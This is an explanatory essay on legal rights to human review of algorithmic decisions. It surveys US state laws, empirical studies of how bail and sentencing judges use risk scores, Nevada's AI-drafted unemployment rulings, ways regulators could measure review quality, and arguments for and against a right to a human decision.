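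A 2024 New Hampshire law requires human review when state agencies use AI to make impactful decisions that they cannot revise, according to *HB 1688 (2024)* (2024), a voter guide from Citizens Count. This test would be awkward to apply to a prison or a parole board. Officials can revise a mistaken decision to hold someone by releasing them, but they cannot restore the time the person has already spent in prison.

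In 2025, California and Utah passed laws requiring police officers who write reports with the help of generative AI to confirm in writing that they have reviewed them. California also makes police departments keep the AI's first draft, so a defence lawyer may be able to see what the officer changed. These laws govern evidence rather than decisions, but California's rule offers a way to check human involvement that Virginia's lacks. If an officer's final reports were identical to the AI drafts in 200 cases, the officer's signature would be weaker evidence of a real review.

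### Lending, hiring and public services

Outside criminal justice, federal measures have mostly offered people human review after a decision has been made. Section 105 of the Online Privacy Act, a 2019 bill that Congress did not pass, contained a right to human review. The nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also called for human consideration of high-risk decisions, including in criminal justice. In March 2024 the White House budget office made part of this mandatory for federal agencies. Where AI affected people's rights, agencies had to provide human consideration of complaints and, where practicable, an opt-out. The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025 with ones that kept human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review for "high-impact" uses, but dropped the opt-out.

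Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before that law took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to areas such as lending, hiring, housing and public benefits, but not to criminal justice. If software materially influenced an adverse decision, the person affected can ask for review by a trained human who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Companies must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the attorney general can enforce the law. Draft rules of August 2026 would also stop reviewers from using automated tools, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. An October draft presumes material influence if the decision-maker reviewed the software's output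 and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful decision-maker may reach the same answer independently. That is true, but companies can rebut the presumption, and they hold the evidence of how their staff decide.

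*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a business uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement. Such a business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The judge who signed 200 orders without opening a file would not meet this definition for any of them. Virginia's legislature did not define the same word in a law that governs who goes to prison.

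## What human decision-makers do with a machine's recommendation

The Virginia judge who signs 200 orders without opening a file is deferring to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency of people to stop checking a system that is usually right. A judge can also make bad decisions by overriding the machine, such as jailing the next five defendants with low risk scores after one who was released commits a notorious crime. A right to a human decision helps people only if the human can depart from the machine's result and tends to do so in the right cases.

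Most of the evidence comes from American courts, where judges may ignore risk scores and researchers can follow defendants through later records. But when a judge jails someone, the records don't show whether that person would have come back to court, a large gap that researchers call the selective labels problem. They work around it by studying courts before and after they adopt a tool, by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who handle similar cases, or by randomly choosing which cases come with a score.

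### How far judges follow the scores

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and made release without cash bail the default for people rated low or moderate risk. The economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law significantly changed the kind of bail judges set, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

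Virginia's judges behaved similarly with scores meant to guide sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. There was no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also studied Virginia's sentencing data and found that judges varied greatly in how they used the scores. The judges they surveyed were just as divided in their opinions of risk assessment. An offender's low score could therefore matter in one courtroom and count for little in another, the kind of inconsistency reformers had hoped the scores would reduce.

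These results count against the common assumption that officials accept whatever a computer recommends. But an average over all cases can hide a strong influence on the close ones. A judge will release most first-time shoplifters with or without a recommendation, so it can change the outcome only when the judge might decide either way. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

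Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the official tool favoured releasing him. On this account, judges respond to that protection as well as to the information in the recommendation. A court that wants judges to weigh a score for themselves might therefore do better to give them the score without a recommendation.

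Judges also seek protection from blame when they are strict. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. An approaching election does not make a risk score more accurate, so these judges were probably trying to avoid public blame.

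*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, reports that judges also used scores selectively to justify punitive conditions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If so, a judge may cite a score that had little to do with the decision, or leave out one that settled it. This is another problem for the rule in *Loomis*, which relies on judges' stated reasons to show whether a score was determinative.

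### Race and departures from the default

Before Kentucky's 2011 law, judges granted release without cash bail to Black and white defendants at similar rates. Afterwards the rate rose to more than 35% for white defendants but only to a little over 25% for Black defendants, *Wired* reported in 2019. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) traced part of the gap to judges' use of discretion. Judges were more likely to override the default of release for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant with the same rating.

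Stevenson, by contrast, found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. The two findings can be reconciled in part because Albright studied the judge's first decision about bail, while Stevenson studied who stayed in jail, and a defendant who has to pay bail may still get out. Geography also matters, because if judges in mostly white rural counties embrace a reform more than judges in mixed urban ones, the statewide gap will widen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Albright's comparison of people with the same rating suggests that geography was not the whole explanation.

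A Black defendant rated moderate risk therefore lost the benefit of the score when a judge made the decision. Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* attributes the disparities to the tools and calls for more research, education for judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm. A new algorithm would not correct judges' unequal departures from its recommendations. To address those, a court would have to compare its judges' departures by race and confront them with the results.

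### Whether overruling the machine improves decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) measures the quality of judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations, using records of bail decisions in one American city from October 2016 onward. Some judges release many more defendants than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

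Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overruled it, and most of them did no better than if they had overruled recommendations at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Angelova and colleagues, these judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events, such as the notorious crime in the example above.

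The result weakens the argument that people should have a human decision because a human might notice what the software missed. Some judges do notice, but defendants cannot choose their judge. If cases are spread evenly, a defendant has about a one in ten chance of getting a judge whose departures from the software's recommendations are an improvement.

The study measures success by whether judges correctly predict misconduct, but judges sometimes have other aims. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were systematically lenient with young offenders, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Courts have long considered young people less to blame for their actions. A judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that it should not determine the sentence, but that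 decision looks like a mistake if reoffending is the only measure.

This defence works better for sentencing than for bail. A sentence is partly a judgment about what someone deserves, while a bail decision is supposed to depend mainly on whether the defendant will return to court and avoid committing new crimes. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied were making bail decisions, so they cannot as easily claim to have been pursuing some other goal.

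### Two trials of the same tool

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial tool that New Jersey uses, in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random whether a case came with a PSA report. The court commissioner who set bail and the lawyers on both sides could see the report in half the hearings, and nobody could see it in the rest.

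*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. When commissioners had the tool's report, their decisions moved modestly towards its advice. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, 58% were released without paying anything when the report was missing, compared with 45% when it was available. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Of the defendants whose cases came with a report, 28% went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

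The researchers offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA separated risky defendants from safe ones poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail seemed to deter almost nobody. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released for free but not if they had to pay a small sum. If that is right, setting bail differently could not have reduced misconduct much, even with a better tool or a wiser commissioner, though the decision still mattered to a defendant who had to raise $500.

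Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test the narrower question of whether decisions made with the report fit defendants' later behaviour better. They did not, and there was no evidence that seeing the report made judges better at picking which recommendations to reject. This is less damning than Angelova and colleagues' finding, perhaps partly because the PSA was weak in Dane County, and judges lose little accuracy by rejecting recommendations that contain little information.

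In June 2026, *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a similar trial in four Utah counties, based on 9,855 cases. Judges there made the first release decision by reading a file, without a hearing, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer could tell them anything. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in about half the cases, the PSA report.

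The table compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations, including recommendations that the judges never saw. The figures are shares of all cases in each group.

| Judge's decision | Dane County, no report | Dane County, with report | Utah, no report | Utah, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
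| Was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

Judges in Dane County were usually more lenient than the tool when they disagreed with it, while judges in Utah were far stricter. Differences in local policy for turning scores into recommendations may explain some of the contrast, but local custom probably explains more. The report still raised judges' agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in both places.

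Utah judges who could see a recommendation to release someone without cash bail rejected it about 72% of the time. Judges who could not see the recommendation made decisions that conflicted with it about 80% of the time, so most of the disagreement reflected how judges normally set bail rather than a review of the tool's advice.

Whether the report improved decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs new crimes, missed court dates and needless bail. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the report under many different weightings. The more they counted bail itself as a harm, the better the decisions made with the report scored, because judges without it imposed bail more often. Under other weightings the comparison was inconclusive.

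In both trials, the same judges decided cases with and without the report. They may have learned from it and changed how they handled the other cases, which would make the trials understate its effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect would change if the judges' responses to the scores had been biased in various ways.

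### Oversight as cover for a bad tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required the human role to be meaningful. Drawing on earlier research of this kind, Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer every criticism of its software by pointing to the official who has the last word, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

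In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a tool with a secret formula and unfinished local testing, largely because a judge would weigh its scores alongside other factors. The court had no evidence that judges could do this well.

The court studies only partly support Green. They show little blind obedience to the machine, and almost none among the Utah judges. But Green's argument does not depend on obedience. Officials who overrule the machine often and badly are also a poor safeguard, and an agency that relies on them offers false reassurance.

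His claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would do without an oversight requirement. If an agency would have dropped a faulty tool without a human to vouch for it, the requirement did harm. If the agency would have run the same tool with no human at all, even inconsistent review may have protected some people. Both surely happen. Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the purpose and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review the case. Few of the laws described so far require such evidence, though most require human involvement.

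### What helps reviewers

Defenders of human review reply that it fails when agencies spend too little on it. They argue that review will improve if reviewers have training, time, authority to change the result and a duty to record their reasons. European regulators' standard of meaningful involvement is based on much the same belief.

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's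 account and other records.

Reviewers in the air-passenger screening that the CJEU considered in 2022 evidently did not treat the computer as infallible either. They rejected at least five out of every six of its matches, although the figure does not show whether they rejected the right ones.

Both groups could consult information beyond the machine's output, and the successful judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues did so. This suggests that reviewers need something more specific than training or time, namely facts the software did not have and a reason to look for them. The Utah judges had few such facts. They could not learn a defendant's explanation for a missed court date, however long they spent on the file.

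Explanations of the software seem to help less than one might expect. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes sessions with eight sitting state judges, who received PSA results along with statements of how the results would have changed if some fact about the defendant had been different. The judges at first mistook these hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored them, since their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges are too few to settle the matter, but a judge who already has the facts may have no use for this kind of explanation. The CJEU suggested much the same kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but for the person refused rather than the decision-maker.

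There is little evidence for the remaining conditions. None of the court studies above varied how much time judges had, how they were trained or whether they had to write down reasons. A duty to give reasons only for departures, like New Jersey's, can even encourage judges to defer to the recommendation. A reviewer with ten minutes probably does better than one with ten seconds, but the existing research doesn't prove that any particular package of safeguards works.

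### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Officials who review a risk score are judging a number, but some have now begun to review entire decisions, including the reasons, drafted by a language model. Nevada's employment agency contracted with Google in August 2024 for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefits. By March 2026 the agency was preparing to use it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The project costs $2.6 million in total. A later opinion piece in the same publication, *Wrong answers, faster*, reports that the agency has introduced the tool and that claimants cannot opt out.

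A claimant who appeals still gets a hearing before a human referee, where each side presents evidence. The tool then goes through the hearing record and documents, checks Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said, "We have to have human review with everything that we do." In a document published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, the state describes the tool as a way to apply the law more consistently and free referees for careful analysis.

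The expected savings depend on how long that review takes. In 2024 officials said the tool would cut the average time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. By 2026 the agency expected human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. A difficult appeal might therefore take 35 minutes instead of three hours, but one that a referee could decide alone in 10 minutes would take longer with the tool. A critic quoted in the headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* objected that the savings appear only "if the review is very cursory".

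Checking a ruling can take much less time than writing one, particularly for a referee who has just heard the witnesses. Nevada's referees are better placed to check a recommendation than a bank clerk who sees only a score. But some errors are harder to catch than others. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to take in every document. Sewell said that the agency had fixed both problems. A referee who knows the law can spot a wrong citation. But a referee can't tell from a fluent draft that the tool missed a document, and has to either remember the document or go back through the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

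Nevada's contract required a success rate of 90%, meaning that state workers judged nine out of ten rulings correct. At exactly that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 70 of them, 30 claimants or employers would receive a wrong ruling; if they caught only 20, the number would be 80. The success rate does not measure how many wrong drafts referees catch. It may also overstate the tool's accuracy if the workers judging the rulings read the tool's answer before forming their own. Referees working alone make mistakes too, and a fair assessment would compare the two error rates.

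Skip Daly, a state senator, worries about habit: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Kentucky's judges, however, paid less attention to their risk scores over time. Daly could still be right about referees, perhaps because rejecting the machine's work takes them more effort. Ignoring a risk score saves a judge a moment's reading, whereas a referee who rejects a draft has to write the ruling, which may take three hours, while other appeals wait. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) warns that staff may feel pressure to approve drafts in haste. It adds that a Nevada court hearing a further appeal may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a mistake the referee overlooks may be very hard to correct later.

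AI-drafted rulings also weaken a standard safeguard, the duty to record reasons. Writing reasons forces an official to think and gives an appeal court something to examine. When software writes them, a complete and well-argued ruling no longer shows that anybody thought about the case. Keeping the AI's first draft, as California requires for police reports, would at least show what the referee had changed.

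### What a regulator could measure

The obvious statistic, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject (the override rate), is not very informative by itself. Suppose two benefit offices each handle 1,000 recommendations a year, and reviewers in both reject 20 of them, or 2%. The override rate is the same even if one office has a good tool and careful reviewers, while the other has a bad tool and reviewers who reject recommendations more or less at random to appear to be doing their job.

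| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 150 |
| Recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Rejections that corrected a mistake | 18 | 3 |
| Rejections that created a mistake | 2 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 9 | 164 |

Reviewers in the careful office removed most of the tool's errors, while those in the careless office made the results slightly worse. A regulator who knew only that each office overruled 2% of recommendations could not tell the offices apart. Requiring every office to overrule at least 5% would not help, because staff would meet the target by rejecting more of them, whether or not the recommendations were wrong.

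To find out which office it was looking at, the regulator could take a random sample of perhaps 200 files and have experienced officials decide them without seeing the tool's recommendation or the original decision. Where the officials disagreed with the tool, the regulator could check what the original reviewer had done. It could also add a few files with known errors to the reviewers' workload and count how many they caught. This would test their attention directly, but the regulator would have to make sure that no planted error harmed a real claimant.

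The Utah figures show why a regulator also needs to know how often reviewers would disagree with the tool without seeing its advice. An office could find out by withholding the recommendation in a random tenth of cases. If officials working alone reach a different answer from the tool in 20% of cases, but reject only 2% of the recommendations they see, the advice is changing many of their decisions. The regulator would still have to determine whether it makes those decisions better.

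Time per case is most useful for detecting reviews that were too short. A referee who approved a 40-page file after 15 seconds did not read it. Having the file open for 20 minutes is much weaker evidence that the referee did read it, since the referee may have been doing something else. Averages can also mislead, because a sensible referee spends two minutes on an easy case and an hour on a hard one. If every review in an office takes about the same time, that is a reason to look more closely.

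Finally, a regulator can track the outcomes of cases where a human overruled the machine. Suppose a bank's clerks approve 80 loans that the software would have refused. If 72 of the borrowers repay, and applicants whom the software only just approved also repay about 90% of the time, the clerks are choosing well. The opposite kind of override is much harder to check, because when a clerk refuses someone the software would have accepted, there is no repayment record. A bank could learn more by lending to a small random selection of those applicants and accepting some losses. A bail court can hardly release people at random after a judge has called them dangerous, so it would have to compare strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did. A county with only two or three judges will not have enough for that comparison.

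## Whether the right can be justified

Nine in ten of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. This finding counts against defending a right to a human decision on the ground that people decide better. Huq examines that defence and three others: that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that a machine's decision is unreasoned or ignores the individual, and that automation harms society in ways no single case reveals. He finds that none of them supports a general right. His argument covers only government decisions that depend on a prediction for which plenty of past data exist, such as bail or eligibility for welfare.

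### Accuracy

Huq reads due process as a limit on how often procedures produce errors across all cases, not a guarantee that each decision will be correct. Courts convict on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, accepting that some innocent people will go to prison, and the Constitution requires only that such errors be rare enough. On this reading, a person whom software wrongly refuses has a complaint only if human officials would have made fewer mistakes overall, and Huq thinks they usually would not. He adds that software can improve and that a right to avoid it may hinder that improvement. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes, and the people who took over had a far lower success rate.

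In the best-known comparison, a study of bail called *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City arrests to predict which defendants would miss court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. To get around the selective labels problem, they took the defendants released by lenient judges and used the algorithm to pick which of them to jail to match the stricter judges' rates.

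In their simulation, an algorithm could have cut failures by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. If judges jail 250 of every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm could jail as few as about 145. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results from national data. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges are swayed by things that don't predict that behaviour, perhaps the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. This counts against Kopp's faith in speaking directly to a judge, because some of what a judge learns from seeing a defendant is misleading.

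These numbers have several limitations. They describe a court in which the algorithm decides alone, whereas judges in real courts see a score and often ignore it. A missed court date is also a crude measure of flight because it doesn't account for excuses. Judges may have other aims, too. The researchers checked some of these, such as avoiding violent crime, but court records rarely show whether a detained defendant would lose a job or leave children without a carer. Huq himself calls the bail evidence ambiguous because the gains depend on how other officials respond to a tool that targets detention more precisely, and they might detain more people.

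The success of one algorithm also doesn't show that others will succeed. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, the tool used in Loomis's case, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Huq's generalisation about machines therefore needs to be tested for each tool, though this finding doesn't show that judges would predict more accurately than COMPAS.

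The records used for training matter too. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model trained on convictions instead of arrests, so that it would not learn from unfounded police suspicion. The researchers regard people with a new conviction as virtually certain to have committed another crime. This is too confident, because many people plead guilty to get out of jail, but convictions are probably still a better measure than arrests.

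Machines are sometimes more accurate than humans, but not always. Someone who cares only about accuracy should want whichever decides better, and so has no reason to insist on a human in advance.

### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

A tool can be equally reliable for two groups and still treat them very differently. Suppose a court uses the same tool for two groups of 1,000 defendants each. If released, 500 people in group A and 300 in group B would reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who would reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags would reoffend.

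| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | about 17% |

A law-abiding person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a wrongful flag as one in group B. This follows from the arithmetic and does not require any prejudice in the formula. Let *p* be the share of a group who would reoffend, *t* the share of those people whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who would reoffend, known as the predictive value. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then

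*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

With *t* and *v* both at 0.6, this comes to 0.4 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.4 for group A and 0.17 for group B. If some flags are wrong, and *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, then groups with different rates of reoffending must also have different rates of wrongful flags. ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS argued about a difference of this kind.

Equalising the rate of wrongful flags creates another inequality. If the tool still caught 300 reoffenders in group A but wrongly flagged only 17% of those who did not reoffend, it would make about 86 wrongful flags instead of 200. About 78% of its flags in group A would then be right, against 60% in group B, so a flag would be stronger evidence of reoffending in group A.

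Equal predictive value is related to calibration. A tool is calibrated if about 30% of the people it rates at a 30% risk reoffend, and likewise for every other level of risk. If a tool has either property, a judge can interpret a result the same way whoever receives it. But a defendant who would not reoffend is concerned with the chance of being wrongly flagged.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. A tool that gave everyone in group A a risk of 50% and everyone in group B a risk of 30% would be perfectly calibrated in this example, even though it used no information about anyone except their group. A court that detained everyone above 40% would jail everyone in group A and no one in group B.

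Huq treats this as a problem of equality that a human decision does not solve, and he is right, because the same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe. Someone still has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and data cannot settle that. The choice requires a human decision about the rule rather than about each defendant, and a legislature or court should make it openly before anyone uses the tool.

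### Taking part and being heard

Huq doubts that a right can rest on people's wish to take part in a decision even when it won't change the result. He argues that American law rarely protects participation for its own sake, and that even the right to choose a defence lawyer mainly protects a defendant's choice of who speaks for them. He also denies that people are always treated with more dignity when a human decides. In a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger discusses a person's failings, perhaps in public, and may take a dislike to that person. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy program that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He suggests that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and one that the next generation may not share.

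If some people feel humiliated by officials and others by machines, the obvious response is to let each person choose. Huq's point is therefore a stronger objection to a ban like Virginia's, which requires a human decision-maker for everyone, than to an opt-out. A hurried hearing also fails to meet courts' own standards, so it doesn't show that people have no interest in a human decision, just as bad lawyers don't show that defendants have no interest in a lawyer.

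Participation can also change the result, as it did for Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman who had lost her chance of housing assistance because of a mistaken background check. Huq answers that for every Catherine there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" who appeals even though the software rightly refused her. Money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and a reviewer cannot easily tell a Catherine from an Elizabeth. Reversing a correct decision can also do harm, because a released defendant may commit a violent crime, or money for a needy claimant may go to someone who does not qualify.

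Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 140 whose refusals were correct. A reviewer corrects 45 of the 60 mistakes. If she also grants 15 of the 140 invalid claims, the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 70. If she grants 60 of them, it rises to 115. Whether the second result is worse than having no appeals depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does compared with a wrongful payment, which a count of errors leaves out.

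Huq uses federal sentencing as an example of how review can go wrong. After the US Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The comparison is imperfect because human judges also imposed the sentences when the guidelines were binding. The example shows the danger of giving officials more discretion, which is not quite the same as adding human review to a machine's decision.

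Huq also argues that if a tool overlooks a relevant fact, the government should add the fact to the tool and help everyone, not just the people who complain. That would fix a missing factor but not a false record. Even an excellent formula can produce a wrongful refusal if a woman's file confuses her with someone of the same name. She may be the only person who can see the mistake, and an audit of the formula might never find it. Huq accepts that individual complaints may help diagnose faults in a system, but he does not think this justifies a right to human review.

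In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) build on the need to correct such mistakes. They propose an individual right to contest a decision, modelled on due process, alongside rules for whole systems. The GDPR grants the right to contest a decision together with the right to human intervention, but one could exist without the other. An agency could let a claimant submit a corrected record and have software decide again. If that reliably corrected the mistake, her interest in a correct result would not require a human. She would need one only where the procedure could not deal with her objection, for instance because nobody had foreseen it.

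### Reasons and the individual case

Officials often act without giving reasons, so Huq concludes that a general demand for reasons would paralyse the state. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which designers supply in advance when they choose what to predict and which data to use. An official cannot easily change those reasons afterwards to suit the result.

But these are reasons for having the rule. A woman whose benefits stop wants to know why the rule led to that result in her case. The CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet requires such an explanation, which the company can give without involving a human in the decision. The demand for reasons is therefore a good argument for a right to an explanation but a weak one for a right to a human decision.

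The complaint that machines judge people by their group is harder to dismiss. Huq does not object to using group evidence for prediction, since states already rely on it when they require seatbelts. He argues that blame is different, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour, so if the screen is another colour, something has gone wrong with her eyesight, whereas the owner has merely been unlucky.

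Huq concludes that punishment based on odds alone will not deter. If a stadium fined every spectator because nine in ten had climbed the fence, nobody would have a reason to buy a ticket. He thinks this matters little in practice, because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. But a sentence usually punishes a past crime as well as guarding against a future one, so a score based on other people's conduct is more troubling at sentencing than at a bail hearing. The remedy is to use evidence about what the defendant did, which Huq points out a machine can also take into account.

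Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that evidence alone cannot settle some decisions. The length of a criminal sentence, unlike the question of whether the defendant committed the crime, has no correct answer because it depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm can estimate the risk of reoffending, but that estimate does not determine how much the risk should count. Similarly, colleges could admit students most consistently by grades and test scores, but they may also want a varied class and exceptions for unusual applicants. Solove and Matsumi think emotion can improve such choices because it helps people recognise what is important.

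One reply is that officials can settle the weights in advance. A legislature could declare that risk may add at most a year to any sentence. That would answer the general question but would not help with a case that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Deciding that a rule should not apply is the kind of moral judgment Solove and Matsumi have in mind.

They also defend human inconsistency, because a prejudiced manager harms only the applicants that manager sees, whereas prejudiced software harms everyone it assesses. Huq makes the opposite point, that officials can correct a machine's bias centrally but must correct biased clerks one by one. Which point matters more depends on whether anyone looks for the bias and has a reason to fix it. A person refused by one bank can try another, but this is little help if every bank buys the same score and nobody outside the scoring company can examine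 it.

### Effects beyond the case

The last arguments Huq considers concern society as a whole. Requiring a human decision may slow the state down, which could be welcome if it limits the spread of armed drones. It may also guard against blind trust in machines, restrain the large organisations that hold most of the data, and let judges develop the law case by case. Huq has some sympathy with these concerns but objects that an individual right is a poor way to address them. Such a right works only when people use it, and the history of online privacy suggests that they readily give up such protections for small rewards. Audits, or breaking up concentrated power, would tackle the problem directly.

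This objection depends on reading Article 22 as an opt-out, as Huq did in 2020. The CJEU has since held that the article is a prohibition, so regulators can enforce it across a whole industry. The wider effects still need proof, but they no longer depend on individuals opting out.

#### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason to have human judges even if machines decided better. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be accused of theft too. Knowing this, the juror judges as an equal, which makes the verdict a form of self-government. Because software does not face prison, they would accept robot judges only when the legal system also has robot defendants.

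Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles are a means to further ends, which AI judges might serve in another way. For example, if the aim is to stop those in power from imposing burdens that they would never bear, strict rules and public control of the software might also achieve this. The objection is serious, but it leaves open what the ends are and whether such controls would achieve them.

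The argument also has a limited scope. A well-paid judge who sentences a homeless man for stealing food could legally change places with him, but is hardly likely to. The argument fits juries best, because jurors are ordinary citizens. Since it concerns the power of citizens over one another, it applies less to a private lender like the one in the Finnish case. It supports a right to human judgment in criminal trials, perhaps including sentencing, but not a right as broad as Article 22.

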